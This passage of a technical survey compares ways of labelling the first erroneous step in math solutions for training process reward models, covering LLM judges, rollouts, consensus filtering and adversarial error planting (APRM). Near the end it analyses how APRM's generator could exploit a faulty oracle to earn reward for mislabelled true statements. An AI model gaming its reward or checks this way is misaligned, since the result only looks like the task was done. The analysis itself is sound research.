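Judges on ProcessBench must decide whether a solution contains an error at all. A mined solution is already known to contain one because its final answer is wrong, and the judge can be told so. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the question, the correct answer and the failed reasoning, states that the reasoning led to an incorrect answer, and asks which step contains the first mistake. The judge may reply only with a step number.

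A judge that knows the counting problem's answer is 33 can work backwards. The solution's answer of 37 is four too high, so it should have subtracted eight instead of four. That narrows the search to steps 5 to 7, but a judge that stops there may mark step 6 ("There are four of these") as the first error because the number four first appears there. The false claim is in step 5, and the contradiction it causes becomes visible in step 6.

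Removing −1 as an option also forces the judge to guess when it finds no error, even if the solution is correct and the automatic checker misgraded it. Keeping the option lets a pipeline discard solutions that the judge marks −1, but these would include solutions with the subtlest errors, which are among those that mining is supposed to collect.

A full reference solution gives the judge more information. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych have a model match each step to the relevant parts of the problem, the reference solution and the other steps, then explain its verdict and label the step right or wrong. One step may match several reference steps, since solutions divide the same reasoning differently. The prompt includes five worked examples, and the model labels the entire solution in one pass. Rizvi and colleagues report that their method used 2.3 times fewer tokens than labelling by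 tree search.

If the reference for the counting problem gives 12 as the least common multiple of 4 and 6, step 5 directly contradicts it. The judge then only has to detect that contradiction and doesn't need to have learned the rule.

Unusual solutions are harder to compare with a reference. The counting problem can also be solved by dividing the integers from 1 into blocks of 12. Each block contains four numbers divisible by 4 or 6, so the eight blocks up to 96 contain 32, and 100 makes 33. A solution that takes this route, omits 100 and answers 32 goes wrong only at the end. But a judge comparing it with a reference that uses 25, 16 and an overlap of eight may reject its first step. SPARE allows a step to match nothing in the reference, and Rizvi and colleagues argue that their method does not penalise valid alternatives.

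They also acknowledge that the labels depend on the quality of the reference solution, and they tested only clean references. A model's own solution with the right answer would be a risky substitute on hard problems, because such solutions often contain a wrong step.

### Accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions

An F1 score alone doesn't show whether a judge misses errors or reports errors that don't exist. The table therefore gives the two accuracies used to compute F1 on two ProcessBench subsets, along with the average F1 on all four. The judges did not receive reference answers. Each open model's judgment was decided by a vote over eight samples, while GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, answered once.

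| Judge | MATH: errors located | MATH: flawless passed | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: flawless passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9% | 2.7% | 32.0% | 0.8% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 36.0% | 94.3% | 19.0% | 96.3% | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.3% | 93.1% | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4% | 76.6% | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78.1% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
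| o1-mini | 83.5% | 95.1% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o have almost the same F1, but GPT-4o reports errors more readily. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen model accepts nine in ten flawless solutions but locates little more than a third of the errors. GPT-4o locates more errors but wrongly reports an error in a third of the flawless solutions. Nearly all mined solutions contain an error, so the share of errors located matters most when labelling them, and GPT-4o does better on that measure.

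That figure can mislead on its own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct locates 32.0% of Omni-MATH errors, nearly as many as a Qwen model nine times its size, but it also flags an error in almost every error-free solution. Many ProcessBench errors occur in the first few steps, so a judge that tends to flag early steps will often be right by chance. This tendency would probably work less well on hard negatives, which tend to contain several correct steps before the first mistake.

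A model that is good at mathematics is not necessarily good at finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which is specialized for mathematics, located only about half as many errors in Omni-MATH solutions as the general-purpose model of the same size.

### Judges in 2026

Those results date from 2024. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on ProcessBench with and without extended thinking. Thinking raised the F1 score of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 83.4 to 84.4, that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 79.8 to 81.0, and that of GPT-5.5 from 72.7 to 80.1. It helped small models far more. Qwen3-4B rose from 54.1 to 73.6, slightly above GPT-5.5 without thinking.

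None of these scores exceeds the 87.9 that o1-mini achieved in 2024. This is only weak evidence that judges have stopped improving, because the two studies used different prompts. Mistakes in ProcessBench's labels may also limit how high even a very good judge can score.

The step numbering in the LSR-Ben prompt may be inconsistent. In the printed version, the instructions number the steps from 0, but the first step is tagged 1. A judge that followed the instructions and ignored the tag would give a step number that is one too low.

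LSR-Ben tests judges outside mathematics, on 3,595 solutions written by fifteen models to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. At least three annotators marked the first error in each solution, and those who disagreed read one another's reasons and could change their answers. Judges do considerably worse on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench. With extended thinking, Gemini 3.8 Flash averages an F1 of 64.4, GPT-5.5 58.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 56.7.

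Sun and colleagues also separate marks that come too early from errors the model marks late or misses. The next table gives their results without extended thinking, with the best-scoring PRM for comparison. The last column is the unweighted average over the nine subjects.

| Model | Error located | Marked too early | Marked late or missed | Flawless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.3% | 24.3% | 24.4% | 86.5% |
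| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.2% | 41.7% | 18.1% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.7% | 16.6% | 56.7% | 82.2% |

GPT-5.5 rarely misses an error, but in four out of ten flawed solutions it marks a step before the first error. The confusing numbering may explain some of these early marks, but it cannot explain why GPT-5.5 reports errors in about 31% of error-free solutions, where the correct reply is −1 under either numbering.

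A model that raises too many false alarms would label many correct steps as wrong in a PRM's training data, but it would still be less likely than the PRM in the table to label a wrong step as correct. Marking the first error too late is probably worse for best-of-N than marking it too early, so GPT-5.5 might be a more useful labeller than its F1 suggests, at least for solutions already known to be wrong.

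These figures don't measure how often a judge marks the step where a contradiction becomes visible, because they combine late marks with complete misses. They also don't measure how many false alarms fall on unusual but valid steps. A judge could wrongly flag a step because it is terse, uses an unfamiliar method or reaches a correct but surprising result.

How a solution is divided into steps also affects the labels. If a step contains several claims, the judge can check the first carefully and accept the rest. If the steps are very short, it can judge a claim before reaching its justification. In LSR-Ben, as in ProcessBench, a language model redrew the step boundaries before annotation, so the scores measure how judges perform on fairly tidy steps. The same judge may produce worse labels in a pipeline that splits raw solutions at blank lines.

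Longer solutions give a judge more places to go wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored lowest (48.3) on deductive reasoning, where solutions averaged 21 steps, and highest (76.0) on inductive reasoning, where they averaged 11. But the subjects differ in more than length, and its highest score was not on the subject with the shortest solutions.

### Long reasoning that corrects itself

Reasoning models often write long solutions that correct their own mistakes, so the earliest error may be harmless. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, ask the judge to label every step and give it two rules for what follows a mistake:

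- **Error propagation:** a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step is right if it corrects the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

A longer version of the counting solution shows how the rules work.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 25 multiples of 4. | right | no error yet |
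| 2. There are 17 multiples of 6. | wrong | new error |
| 3. The sum is 42. | wrong | propagation |
| 4. But 6 × 17 = 102, so there are 16 and the sum is 41. | right | cessation |
| 5. Numbers divisible by both are divisible by 24. | wrong | new error |
| 6. There are four of these, so the answer is 37. | wrong | propagation |

If every step is labeled, a pipeline can skip the harmless miscount in step 2 and look for the start of the last unbroken run of wrong steps, which here is step 5. That is the most useful step to find in a hard negative, though Yang and colleagues train on all the labels and do not pick it out.

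Under the rules, the judge must track what each step depends on. If step 4 had been presented as a fresh approach but reused the figure of 17, it would have looked like a recovery while still depending on the mistake.

Yang and colleagues had people with bachelor's or graduate degrees check the judges' work on solutions to problems from MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A step counted as correctly labelled only if both the label and the stated reason were acceptable. GPT-4o reached 66.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.6% and o1, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, 96.3%. The checkers saw each judge's label and explanation, which may have made them more willing to agree.

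If o1's labeling mistakes were independent across steps, it would label every step correctly in about 61% of the MATH500 solutions, which averaged 13 steps, and 38% of the AIME solutions, which averaged 26.

Rollout labels can be inconsistent on this kind of reasoning. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two completers. The completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps and agreed less often on longer solutions. Labelling about a million steps with eight rollouts each took roughly 23,040 GPU hours.

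Labels beyond the first error helped modestly. When a PRM chose among 64 solutions on MATH500, training on all the labels gave 79.2% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for training on labels that stopped at the first error. The gap closed when the second training set was expanded with more solutions until it had as many labels as the first. On this test, the extra labels reduced the number of solutions needed but did not produce a better PRM than the same number of labels that stopped at the first error.

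### Errors shared by the judge and the PRM

A judge can have good average accuracy and still fail on hard negatives. Suppose a PRM misses 30% of errors and a judge misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the judge misses 20% of the errors that the PRM missed, which are the ones that mining collects. But if both miss the same 15% of all errors, the judge misses half of the errors that mining collects, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

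The judge is more likely to miss the same errors as the PRM if the two models share a base model or were trained on similar text. If both have learned the false rule that numbers divisible by 4 and 6 are divisible by 24, the PRM will score step 5 highly and the judge will mark it correct. Voting over more samples from that judge will not catch the error.

On 300 wrong solutions, Liu and colleagues compared the first error found by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM trained partly on judge labels, with the step identified by o1. o1 had access to the correct answer. The two models agreed on 60.3% of the solutions. The PRM marked an earlier step than o1 in 25.0% and a later one in 9.3%, and it found no error in 3.3%. o1 gave no readable answer for the remaining 2%.

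This measures agreement between the PRM and o1, and both can pick the same wrong step. With the same score threshold, the PRM matched the human experts' label on 63.2% of the 1,700 wrong-answer solutions in ProcessBench, which is close to its rate of agreement with o1. We would expect this if o1 were usually right. But the two sets of solutions came from different sources, and the 300 solutions in the o1 comparison have no human labels, so some of the matches could be shared mistakes. o1 is also unrelated to the PRM, so the comparison provides little evidence about judges from the PRM's own model family.

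LSR-Ben offers indirect evidence that judges and PRMs have different weaknesses. Its four best PRMs marked late or missed 67.2% of errors that came from false background knowledge, such as a wrong rule, while its four best judges did so for 28.9%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model could complement each other. This is encouraging for errors like the one in step 5, but the averages do not show whether judges and PRMs miss errors in the same solutions. None of the four judges shared a model family with the PRMs, so the result may not hold for a closely related pair.

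ProcessBench would allow a direct test. Researchers could run a PRM and a judge on the same flawed solutions, then compare the judge's miss rate on errors the PRM missed with its miss rate on errors the PRM caught. Even unrelated models would miss some of the same errors, because certain errors are hard for any reader to see. A second judge of similar accuracy from another model family would therefore be needed to show how much of the overlap comes from the relationship between the models.

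## Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and agreement between rollouts and judge

Rollouts and judges tend to fail for different reasons, so if both identify the same step, that step is more likely to be the first error. Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, used this idea to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, two open PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Their method, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only if rollouts and a judge locate the first error at the same step.

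### How the filter works

The researchers collected about 500,000 problems with reference answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen's math models. They split the solutions at blank lines and gave each step a hard label based on eight rollouts.

The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the problem and the solution but no reference answer. It had to analyse the paragraphs in order, stop at the first error and then label the solution correct or incorrect. In a rejected solution, the last paragraph it analysed was therefore the one where it found the first error.

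The counting solution, whose first error is step 5, shows the possible outcomes.

| Rollouts mark | Judge marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| step 5 | step 5 | kept with the correct label |
| step 7 | step 5 | discarded, although the judge is right |
| step 5 | no error | discarded, although the rollouts are right |
| step 3 | step 7 | discarded |
| step 7 | step 7 | kept with the wrong label |

The filter does not establish whether the rollouts or the judge is right when they disagree. It also discards every wrong-answer solution that the judge accepts. Rollouts from the last step of such a solution can only repeat its wrong answer, so they always indicate an error, which contradicts the judge.

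### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues compared labelling methods by training PRMs from the same 7B base model on different data. The best-of-8 column gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks when each PRM picked the solution with the highest product of step scores from eight candidates.

| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
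| Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Qwen's rollout labels | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge labels | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Rollouts and judge agree | 350,000 | 65.7% | 46.3 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The second and third rows use the same 860,000 solutions, so the 6.4-point difference in F1 comes from the labels. Human labels did best with the least data, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems and half of ProcessBench is harder than MATH. However, the PRM800K solutions came from a different model, as in the OmegaPRM comparison.

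The accuracies behind the F1 scores show how differently the labels fail.

| Training labels | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: flawless passed | OlympiadBench: errors located | OlympiadBench: flawless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The PRM trained on rollout labels located the most errors on grade-school problems. On Olympiad problems, however, it rejected more than half of the flawless solutions, as we would expect if many of its training labels on hard problems marked correct steps as wrong. The PRM trained on judge labels accepted nearly every flawless solution but located only a quarter of the errors, probably because the judge had also missed many errors in the training data.

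Filtering removed about 60% of the solutions and left F1 almost the same as with the judge labels alone. F1 was clearly better than with rollouts alone, but in this result the filter's only advantage over the judge is a smaller training set. Filtering doesn't reduce the work of labelling, since the researchers had to run both methods on all 860,000 solutions before they could discard any.

### The larger run

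The filter looked much better on 3 million solutions, of which it kept 1.5 million. With hard labels, F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5 after filtering, and best-of-8 accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%.

Without filtering, increasing the data from 860,000 solutions to 3 million raised F1 only from 40.1 to 40.2, whereas with filtering, going from 350,000 solutions to 1.5 million added 20 points. One explanation is that the errors in rollout labels follow a pattern, so more data only repeats them, while filtering removes enough of them for extra data to help.

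Two gaps in the experiment weaken that explanation. The smaller dataset used solutions only from the older Qwen2-Math models, whereas the larger one also included solutions from Qwen2.5-Math, so the two runs differ in more than size. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues report no PRM trained on judge labels for all 3 million solutions. Judge labels alone matched the filter in the smaller run and might have done so again in the larger one. The result therefore shows that adding a judge to rollouts helps a great deal, but not that requiring agreement works better than using judge labels alone.

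The final 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 78.3. The smaller model scored well above GPT-4o and the judge that helped label its data, but both PRMs scored below o1-mini. The paper does not explain why the smaller model scored seven points higher than the 66.5 from the run with 1.5 million solutions.

### Hard labels, soft labels and thresholds

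Soft labels gained much less from the filter than hard labels did. Both gave an F1 of 40.2 before filtering, but soft labels reached only 49.3 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step's correctness is a fixed fact, so a label that also reflects the completer's chance of success adds noise. In the counting solution, steps 1 and 2 would get soft labels of 0.75 even though both are correct.

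This appears to conflict with OmegaPRM, where soft labels worked better than hard ones. Filtering may explain the difference. A soft label is most useful on a false step from which a few rollouts recover, such as step 5 (0.25), because the hard label for that step would be positive. But if the judge correctly places the first error at step 5 and the rollouts place it at step 7, the filter discards the solution. The remaining soft labels then mostly lower the targets for true steps. The loss function may also have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

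A stricter hard label might be a simpler way to catch step 5 in the counting solution. If a step needed at least three successes in eight rollouts to count as right, the first error would fall there instead of at step 7. Zhang and colleagues tried every possible cutoff on the 3 million unfiltered solutions.

| Successes needed out of 8 | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 40.2 |
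| 2 | 65.3% | 40.2 |
| 3 | 65.0% | 39.0 |
| 4 | 64.8% | 37.9 |
| 5 | 64.9% | 36.6 |
| 6 | 64.5% | 35.6 |
| 7 | 64.6% | 33.6 |
| 8 | 64.4% | 29.5 |

Raising the cutoff marks fewer wrong prefixes as right but more right prefixes as wrong. In the earlier hard problem, rollouts succeed 20% of the time from a right prefix and 10% from a wrong one. Requiring two successes instead of one cuts the share of wrong prefixes marked right from 57% to 19%, but raises the share of right prefixes marked wrong from 17% to 50%. Requiring all eight rollouts to succeed would reject 83% of right prefixes even on a problem where rollouts succeed 80% of the time. No single cutoff suits both easy and hard problems, whereas a judge can reject step 5 without changing the labels of difficult but sound steps.

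### Why best-of-8 accuracy barely moved

The five PRMs in the first comparison had best-of-8 accuracies between 64.3% and 65.9%, although the highest F1 was nearly twice the lowest. All five did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%, and the PRM trained on human labels came second to last.

Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is flawed. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly picked some with right answers and checked them by hand. They found errors in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

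A PRM can lose accuracy by correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. If only one of eight solutions to an OlympiadBench problem reaches the right answer, there is roughly a 27% chance that its reasoning is flawed. If it is, a perfect judge of steps would reject all eight and might return any of them, while a model that had only learned to recognise plausible answers could still choose the right one.

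Most PRMs accept these flawed solutions. On the 521 ProcessBench solutions that combine a right answer with a wrong step, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located an average of 3.8% of the errors. The average was 22.2% with Qwen's rollout labels, 26.2% with judge labels and 38.2% with human labels. The order of these last three is the reverse of their best-of-8 ranking. Zhang and colleagues describe the whole ranking as reversed, but the Math-Shepherd PRM came last on both measures.

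The two final PRMs located the first erroneous step in an average of 53.9% and 58.1% of solutions. These averages weight each dataset equally, so the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Weighting each solution equally raises the figures to about 56% and 66%.

Some PRMs also seem to judge the answer more than the steps before it. In the solutions each PRM chose, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the last step, which usually states the answer, had the lowest score. The share was 54.6% for one version of EurusPRM, which learns step scores from whole-solution labels, and 44.5% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM. It was about 18% for both final Qwen models.

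Rollout labels could contribute to this pattern, because the label on the last step depends entirely on whether the answer is right. But the share was only 9.8% when Zhang and colleagues trained their own base model on the Math-Shepherd data, so such labels do not make the pattern inevitable. A low score on the last step can also be appropriate if the mistake is there.

The rule for combining step scores had a larger effect on best-of-8 than the source of the labels.

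| Training labels | Lowest score | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (860,000) | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| Judge (860,000) | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Human | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

Rollout labels came last under one rule and first under the other two. With the last score, they reached 66.7%, higher than majority voting, but a PRM used this way works much like an outcome reward model. Best-of-8 results are therefore weak evidence of which method locates first errors more accurately.

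The final seven-billion-parameter PRM, though much better at finding errors, reached 67.6% on this test, only 1.4 points above majority voting. When it chose among 64 solutions on a partly different set of six benchmarks, it scored 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for majority voting.

### What agreement buys

The value of agreement depends on how often the two methods make the same mistake. Suppose they locate the first error with probabilities a and b, and whether one is right does not affect whether the other is. Let c be the chance that two wrong marks fall on the same step. Then

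share kept = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)c

precision = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)c),

where precision is the share of kept solutions with the correct label.

Suppose a wrong solution has ten possible positions for the first error, and one labeller is right 50% of the time and another 60%. Both are right in 30% of cases and both are wrong in 20%. If wrong marks are spread evenly over the nine other positions, they coincide one time in nine, so the labellers agree on a wrong label in 2.2% of cases.

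| How often two wrong marks coincide | Solutions kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| One time in nine | 32% | 93% |
| Half the time | 40% | 75% |
| Always | 50% | 60% |

If two mediocre labellers' errors are spread evenly across the steps, keeping only the solutions on which they agree produces a rather accurate dataset. If they instead mark the same wrong step whenever both are wrong, this filter discards half of the data and is no more precise than the more accurate labeller alone. The filter also keeps a larger share of solutions as its precision falls, so a large share may mean that the two methods make the same mistakes.

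Rollouts and a judge can agree on a step that comes after the first error. In the counting solution, rollouts stop recovering at step 7, after the solution subtracts the wrong overlap. A judge that missed the false rule in step 5 might detect at the same point that the total cannot be right. Both methods would then mark step 7 as the first error, and the filter would keep that label. Zhang and colleagues also took their completers and judge from the same model family, which could make shared errors more likely.

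The agreement experiment in *Athena* is the nearest thing to a test of independence, and its result was close to what independent errors would predict. But Wang and colleagues used two completers from different families, Mistral and Qwen. The completers also labelled individual steps as right or wrong, so they always agreed when both were wrong about a step, and precision was high only because each completer was usually right. The result therefore does not measure how often a rollout label and a judge from the same family pick the same wrong step in a long solution.

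### What the filter discards

The calculation so far treats all solutions as equally hard to label, but a subtle error lowers the accuracy of both methods. Suppose the methods' average accuracies of 50% and 60% are each taken over an easy half and a hard half of the solutions, with wrong marks spread evenly over nine positions in each half.

| Solutions | Rollouts right | Judge right | Kept | Correct among those kept |
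|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 80% | 90% | 72% | over 99% |
| Hard half | 20% | 30% | 12% | 49% |
| All | 50% | 60% | 42% | 92% |

About half of the labels on hard solutions in the filtered dataset are wrong, but these solutions make up only a seventh of the data, so the dataset looks excellent overall. Checking a random sample would mostly confirm the labels on easy solutions.

Hard negatives probably resemble the harder half of ProcessBench. A judge trained similarly to the PRM may accept their errors, in which case the filter discards the solution. If the PRM learned from rollouts, the rollouts are also likely to mark the error too late, and the filter then discards the solution when the judge marks the true error. Zhang and colleagues' judge failed to locate most of the Omni-MATH errors in ProcessBench, and the filter cannot correctly label more solutions than the judge does.

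No direct evidence shows how serious this loss is. Zhang and colleagues report that the filter kept about 40% of one dataset and half of another, but they do not break these shares down by difficulty, PRM score or whether the answer was right. The kept data presumably include many sound solutions in which both methods found no error, so the filter would probably keep a smaller share of a mined dataset, where every answer is wrong. ProcessBench already has expert labels, so running the filter on it would show what share of each subset the filter keeps and how accurate the kept labels are.

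On Omni-MATH, the final seven-billion-parameter PRM located 55.2% of errors and passed 83.0% of error-free solutions, compared with 13.3% and 41.9% for the model trained on 3 million unfiltered rollout labels. Whatever the filter removed, it left enough useful examples for the PRM to improve greatly on hard problems.

It also improved on solutions that the filter should mostly discard. If a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, rollouts will usually find no error, so the filter drops the solution whenever the judge finds one. Yet the final PRM located over half of the errors in such solutions, presumably because it had been trained on similar mistakes in solutions with wrong answers. This would not help with a misconception both labellers share, since they would rarely mark it correctly in any solution.

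The discarded solutions could still be useful if people labelled them, because disagreement between the two methods is a sign that at least one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and they say that how to use existing human labels alongside automatic ones is largely unexplored.

### Other ways to combine evidence

*SCAN* corrects doubtful rollout labels, but most later systems that add a second source of evidence still filter them out. These systems differ mainly in what they compare. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed both sides of the comparison. Its rollout test divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it and marks the step wrong if the ratio is below 0.8. In the counting solution, the rate falls from 0.88 after step 4 to 0.25 after step 5, a ratio of 0.29, so the test marks step 5 wrong. If the judge does too, the filter keeps a solution that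 Zhang and colleagues' rule would have discarded.

Ratios are unreliable when successes are rare, so Zhao and colleagues used more rollouts on harder problems, from 32 to 128 per step. Even 128 may be too few. If the true success rate is 5% both before and after a correct step, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8 about a third of the time by chance.

Their judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, wrote and ran code to check each step. For step 5, a short program could list the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by both 4 and 6, and 12 would appear first. The pipeline discarded a solution if the rollouts and the judge disagreed on any step, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues report that their seven-billion-parameter PRM beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on ProcessBench when it averaged several judgements of each step. But their PRM also reasons and runs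 code before scoring a step, so the gain can't be attributed to better labels alone.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compared two filters for the written critiques used to train a PRM. One kept 65,000 critiques whose verdicts matched trusted labels on every step, and the other kept 128,000 whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. The PRM trained on the smaller set guided beam search considerably better. For wrong solutions, the looser filter would accept a critique that placed the error at the wrong step, as long as it also marked the last step as incorrect.

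In *GroundedPRM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge with Wolfram Alpha, which solves equations and checks calculations. They object that consensus filtering passes on the judge's hallucinations. This happens only where the rollouts make the same mistake, but an outside program should be less likely than another language model to share it. In an example on the project page, a solution adds nine quiz scores and gets 570 instead of 630. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepts the sum, while Wolfram Alpha catches the error.

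However, the program can only check the question that a language model writes for it. For the counting solution, asking for the least common multiple of 4 and 6 would expose the false rule, but asking how many multiples of 24 there are up to 100 would return four and appear to confirm the solution. The researchers acknowledge that the program catches arithmetic errors but often misses deeper flaws in logic.

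GroundedPRM combines its two signals into one score instead of requiring them to agree. It explores continuations in a search tree and gives each checked step +1 or −1. A step's value combines its own check, the average of the checks on later steps, and a weighted +1 or −1 for the final answer. The sign of the combined score becomes the label. This keeps steps on which the signals conflict, but it can overrule a correct check. Suppose the program confirms a step, two of the three later steps fail, the answer is wrong and all weights are 1. The step's value in that continuation is 1 − 1/3 − 1, or −1/3, so a correct step counts as wrong unless other continuations outweigh this one.

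GroundedPRM, trained on 40,000 examples, had an average ProcessBench F1 of 39.7. Training on the step checks alone gave 35.0, and training on outcomes alone gave 1.7. The researchers present 39.7 as the best result for a model trained on automatic labels, but their comparison leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which reached 73.5 with far more data and a base model specialised in mathematics.

A fairer comparison uses the same base model and equal amounts of data. With 10,000 examples, GroundedPRM scored 35.0, while a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 25.9. With 40,000 examples, they scored 39.7 and 39.0. Checking steps with a program seems to help most when data is scarce, but the PRM trained on human labels improved faster as the dataset grew.

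## APRM and training against planted errors

The methods described so far start with a wrong solution and look for its first error. Planting an error avoids this search. A program or language model alters one step of a correct solution and records which step it changed. If the earlier steps are right and the altered step is wrong, the altered step must be the first error. The remaining question is whether the alteration made the step wrong.

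*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) introduces APRM, which trains two language models against each other. A generator alters correct steps so that they are wrong but look right, and a PRM judges the results. As the PRM improves, the generator has to find errors that the PRM still misses. Mining instead looks for such errors in solutions that models wrote without being asked to plant any.

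### The generator and the PRM

APRM starts from the worked solutions in the MATH training set, whose steps it treats as correct. For the counting problem, such a solution might contain the step "Numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are divisible by 12." The generator can change 12 to 24, which produces the false claim in step 5 of the counting solution. The PRM reads the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, then classifies the altered step as right or wrong. An automatic checker, the oracle, labels the step, and this label determines the rewards for both the generator and the PRM.

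| Oracle's label | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | +1 | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | +1 |
| right | right | −1 | +1 |
| right | wrong | −1 | −1 |

Let w be the share of alterations that the oracle labels wrong, and a the share of those that the PRM accepts. The generator's average reward is

wa − (1 − w).

If the generator makes crude errors, 95% of its altered steps might be wrong, but the PRM might accept only 10% of those, for an average reward of 0.045. With subtler edits, only 80% might be wrong, but if the PRM accepts half of those, the average reward rises to 0.20. The generator can therefore get a higher reward from subtler edits even if more of them leave the step correct.

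The generator and the PRM both start from Llama-3.1-8B, and each gets five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's training examples are unaltered steps, and the other half are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator. Without the older errors, a PRM that had learned to reject the claim about 24 could start accepting it again while training on newer errors.

Juneja and colleagues illustrate the generator's progress with a problem about a die whose odd or even faces change after the first roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounts the odd faces. After 1,000, it misreads the rule and doubles every face. After 3,000, it correctly finds that the chance of rolling a 2 is 1/3 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, but it weights the two cases equally and gets 1/4. The first case is half as likely as the second, so the correct answer is 2/9. This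 last error is much harder to spot, because each calculation is correct on its own.

### How the oracle labels a step

The oracle first checks that the altered step is similar enough to the original for the alteration to be plausible, then looks for mathematical and structural differences between the two. The table shows these checks applied to the change from 12 to 24.

| Check | Condition | Result for the counting step |
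|---|---|---|
| Length | half to twice the original | passes |
| Edit distance | at most 35% | passes, with 2 of 54 characters changed |
| Similarity of meaning, from an embedding model | 0.5 to 0.9 | uncertain |
| Symbolic and numeric value | differs from the original | differs |
| Algebra | contains an illegal operation, such as division by zero | no fault found |
| Theorem preconditions | a required condition does not hold | probably no fault found |
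| Units | are inconsistent | no fault found |
| Shared numbers and names | overlap of 0.5 to 0.95 | passes at 0.5 |
| Roles of variables | differ from the original | no difference found |

The similarity check may reject this edit. An embedding model represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, and two sentences that differ only in one numeral often get a similarity above 0.9. The generator might then also have to reword the step while keeping enough of the original text to pass the edit-distance check.

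The published rule for combining the checks also looks wrong. It labels a step incorrect only if all seven mathematical and structural checks find an error. The claim about 24 would then count as correct, because it contains no illegal algebra or inconsistent units. The actual program presumably requires fewer checks to find an error, but the description omits the number.

### What a faulty check rewards

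A step can differ from the original and still be correct. For example, "Numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are divisible by 2" is true, although its value differs from the original. If the oracle fails every step with a different value, it labels this true statement wrong. A PRM that correctly accepts the statement then loses a point, and the generator gains one.

Training makes this worse than an ordinary labelling mistake. Suppose the PRM catches half of the generator's real errors, so each error earns an average reward of 0.5. A true statement that the oracle always labels wrong earns 1 for as long as the PRM accepts it. Training therefore pushes the generator to produce more of these statements and the PRM to reject them. A fault that affects 5% of random edits could then affect a much larger share of the training data.

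The oracle can also make the opposite mistake and label a wrong step correct, which leaves gaps in the training data. "Numbers divisible by 4 or 6 are divisible by 12" is false, but it contains the same numbers as the original step, so the symbolic and numeric checks might find no difference. If the oracle labels it correct, the generator loses a point even when the PRM accepts the step. The generator then learns to avoid this kind of error, so the PRM sees few examples of it in training.

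Juneja and colleagues chose the oracle's thresholds by validation and report that small changes to them made little difference. They do not report how often the oracle's labels agree with human ones. An early sample would not be enough to measure this, because the generator may learn to exploit the oracle later in training. Comparing the oracle's labels with human ones on samples from both the start and end of training would show whether it had.

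### Results by benchmark

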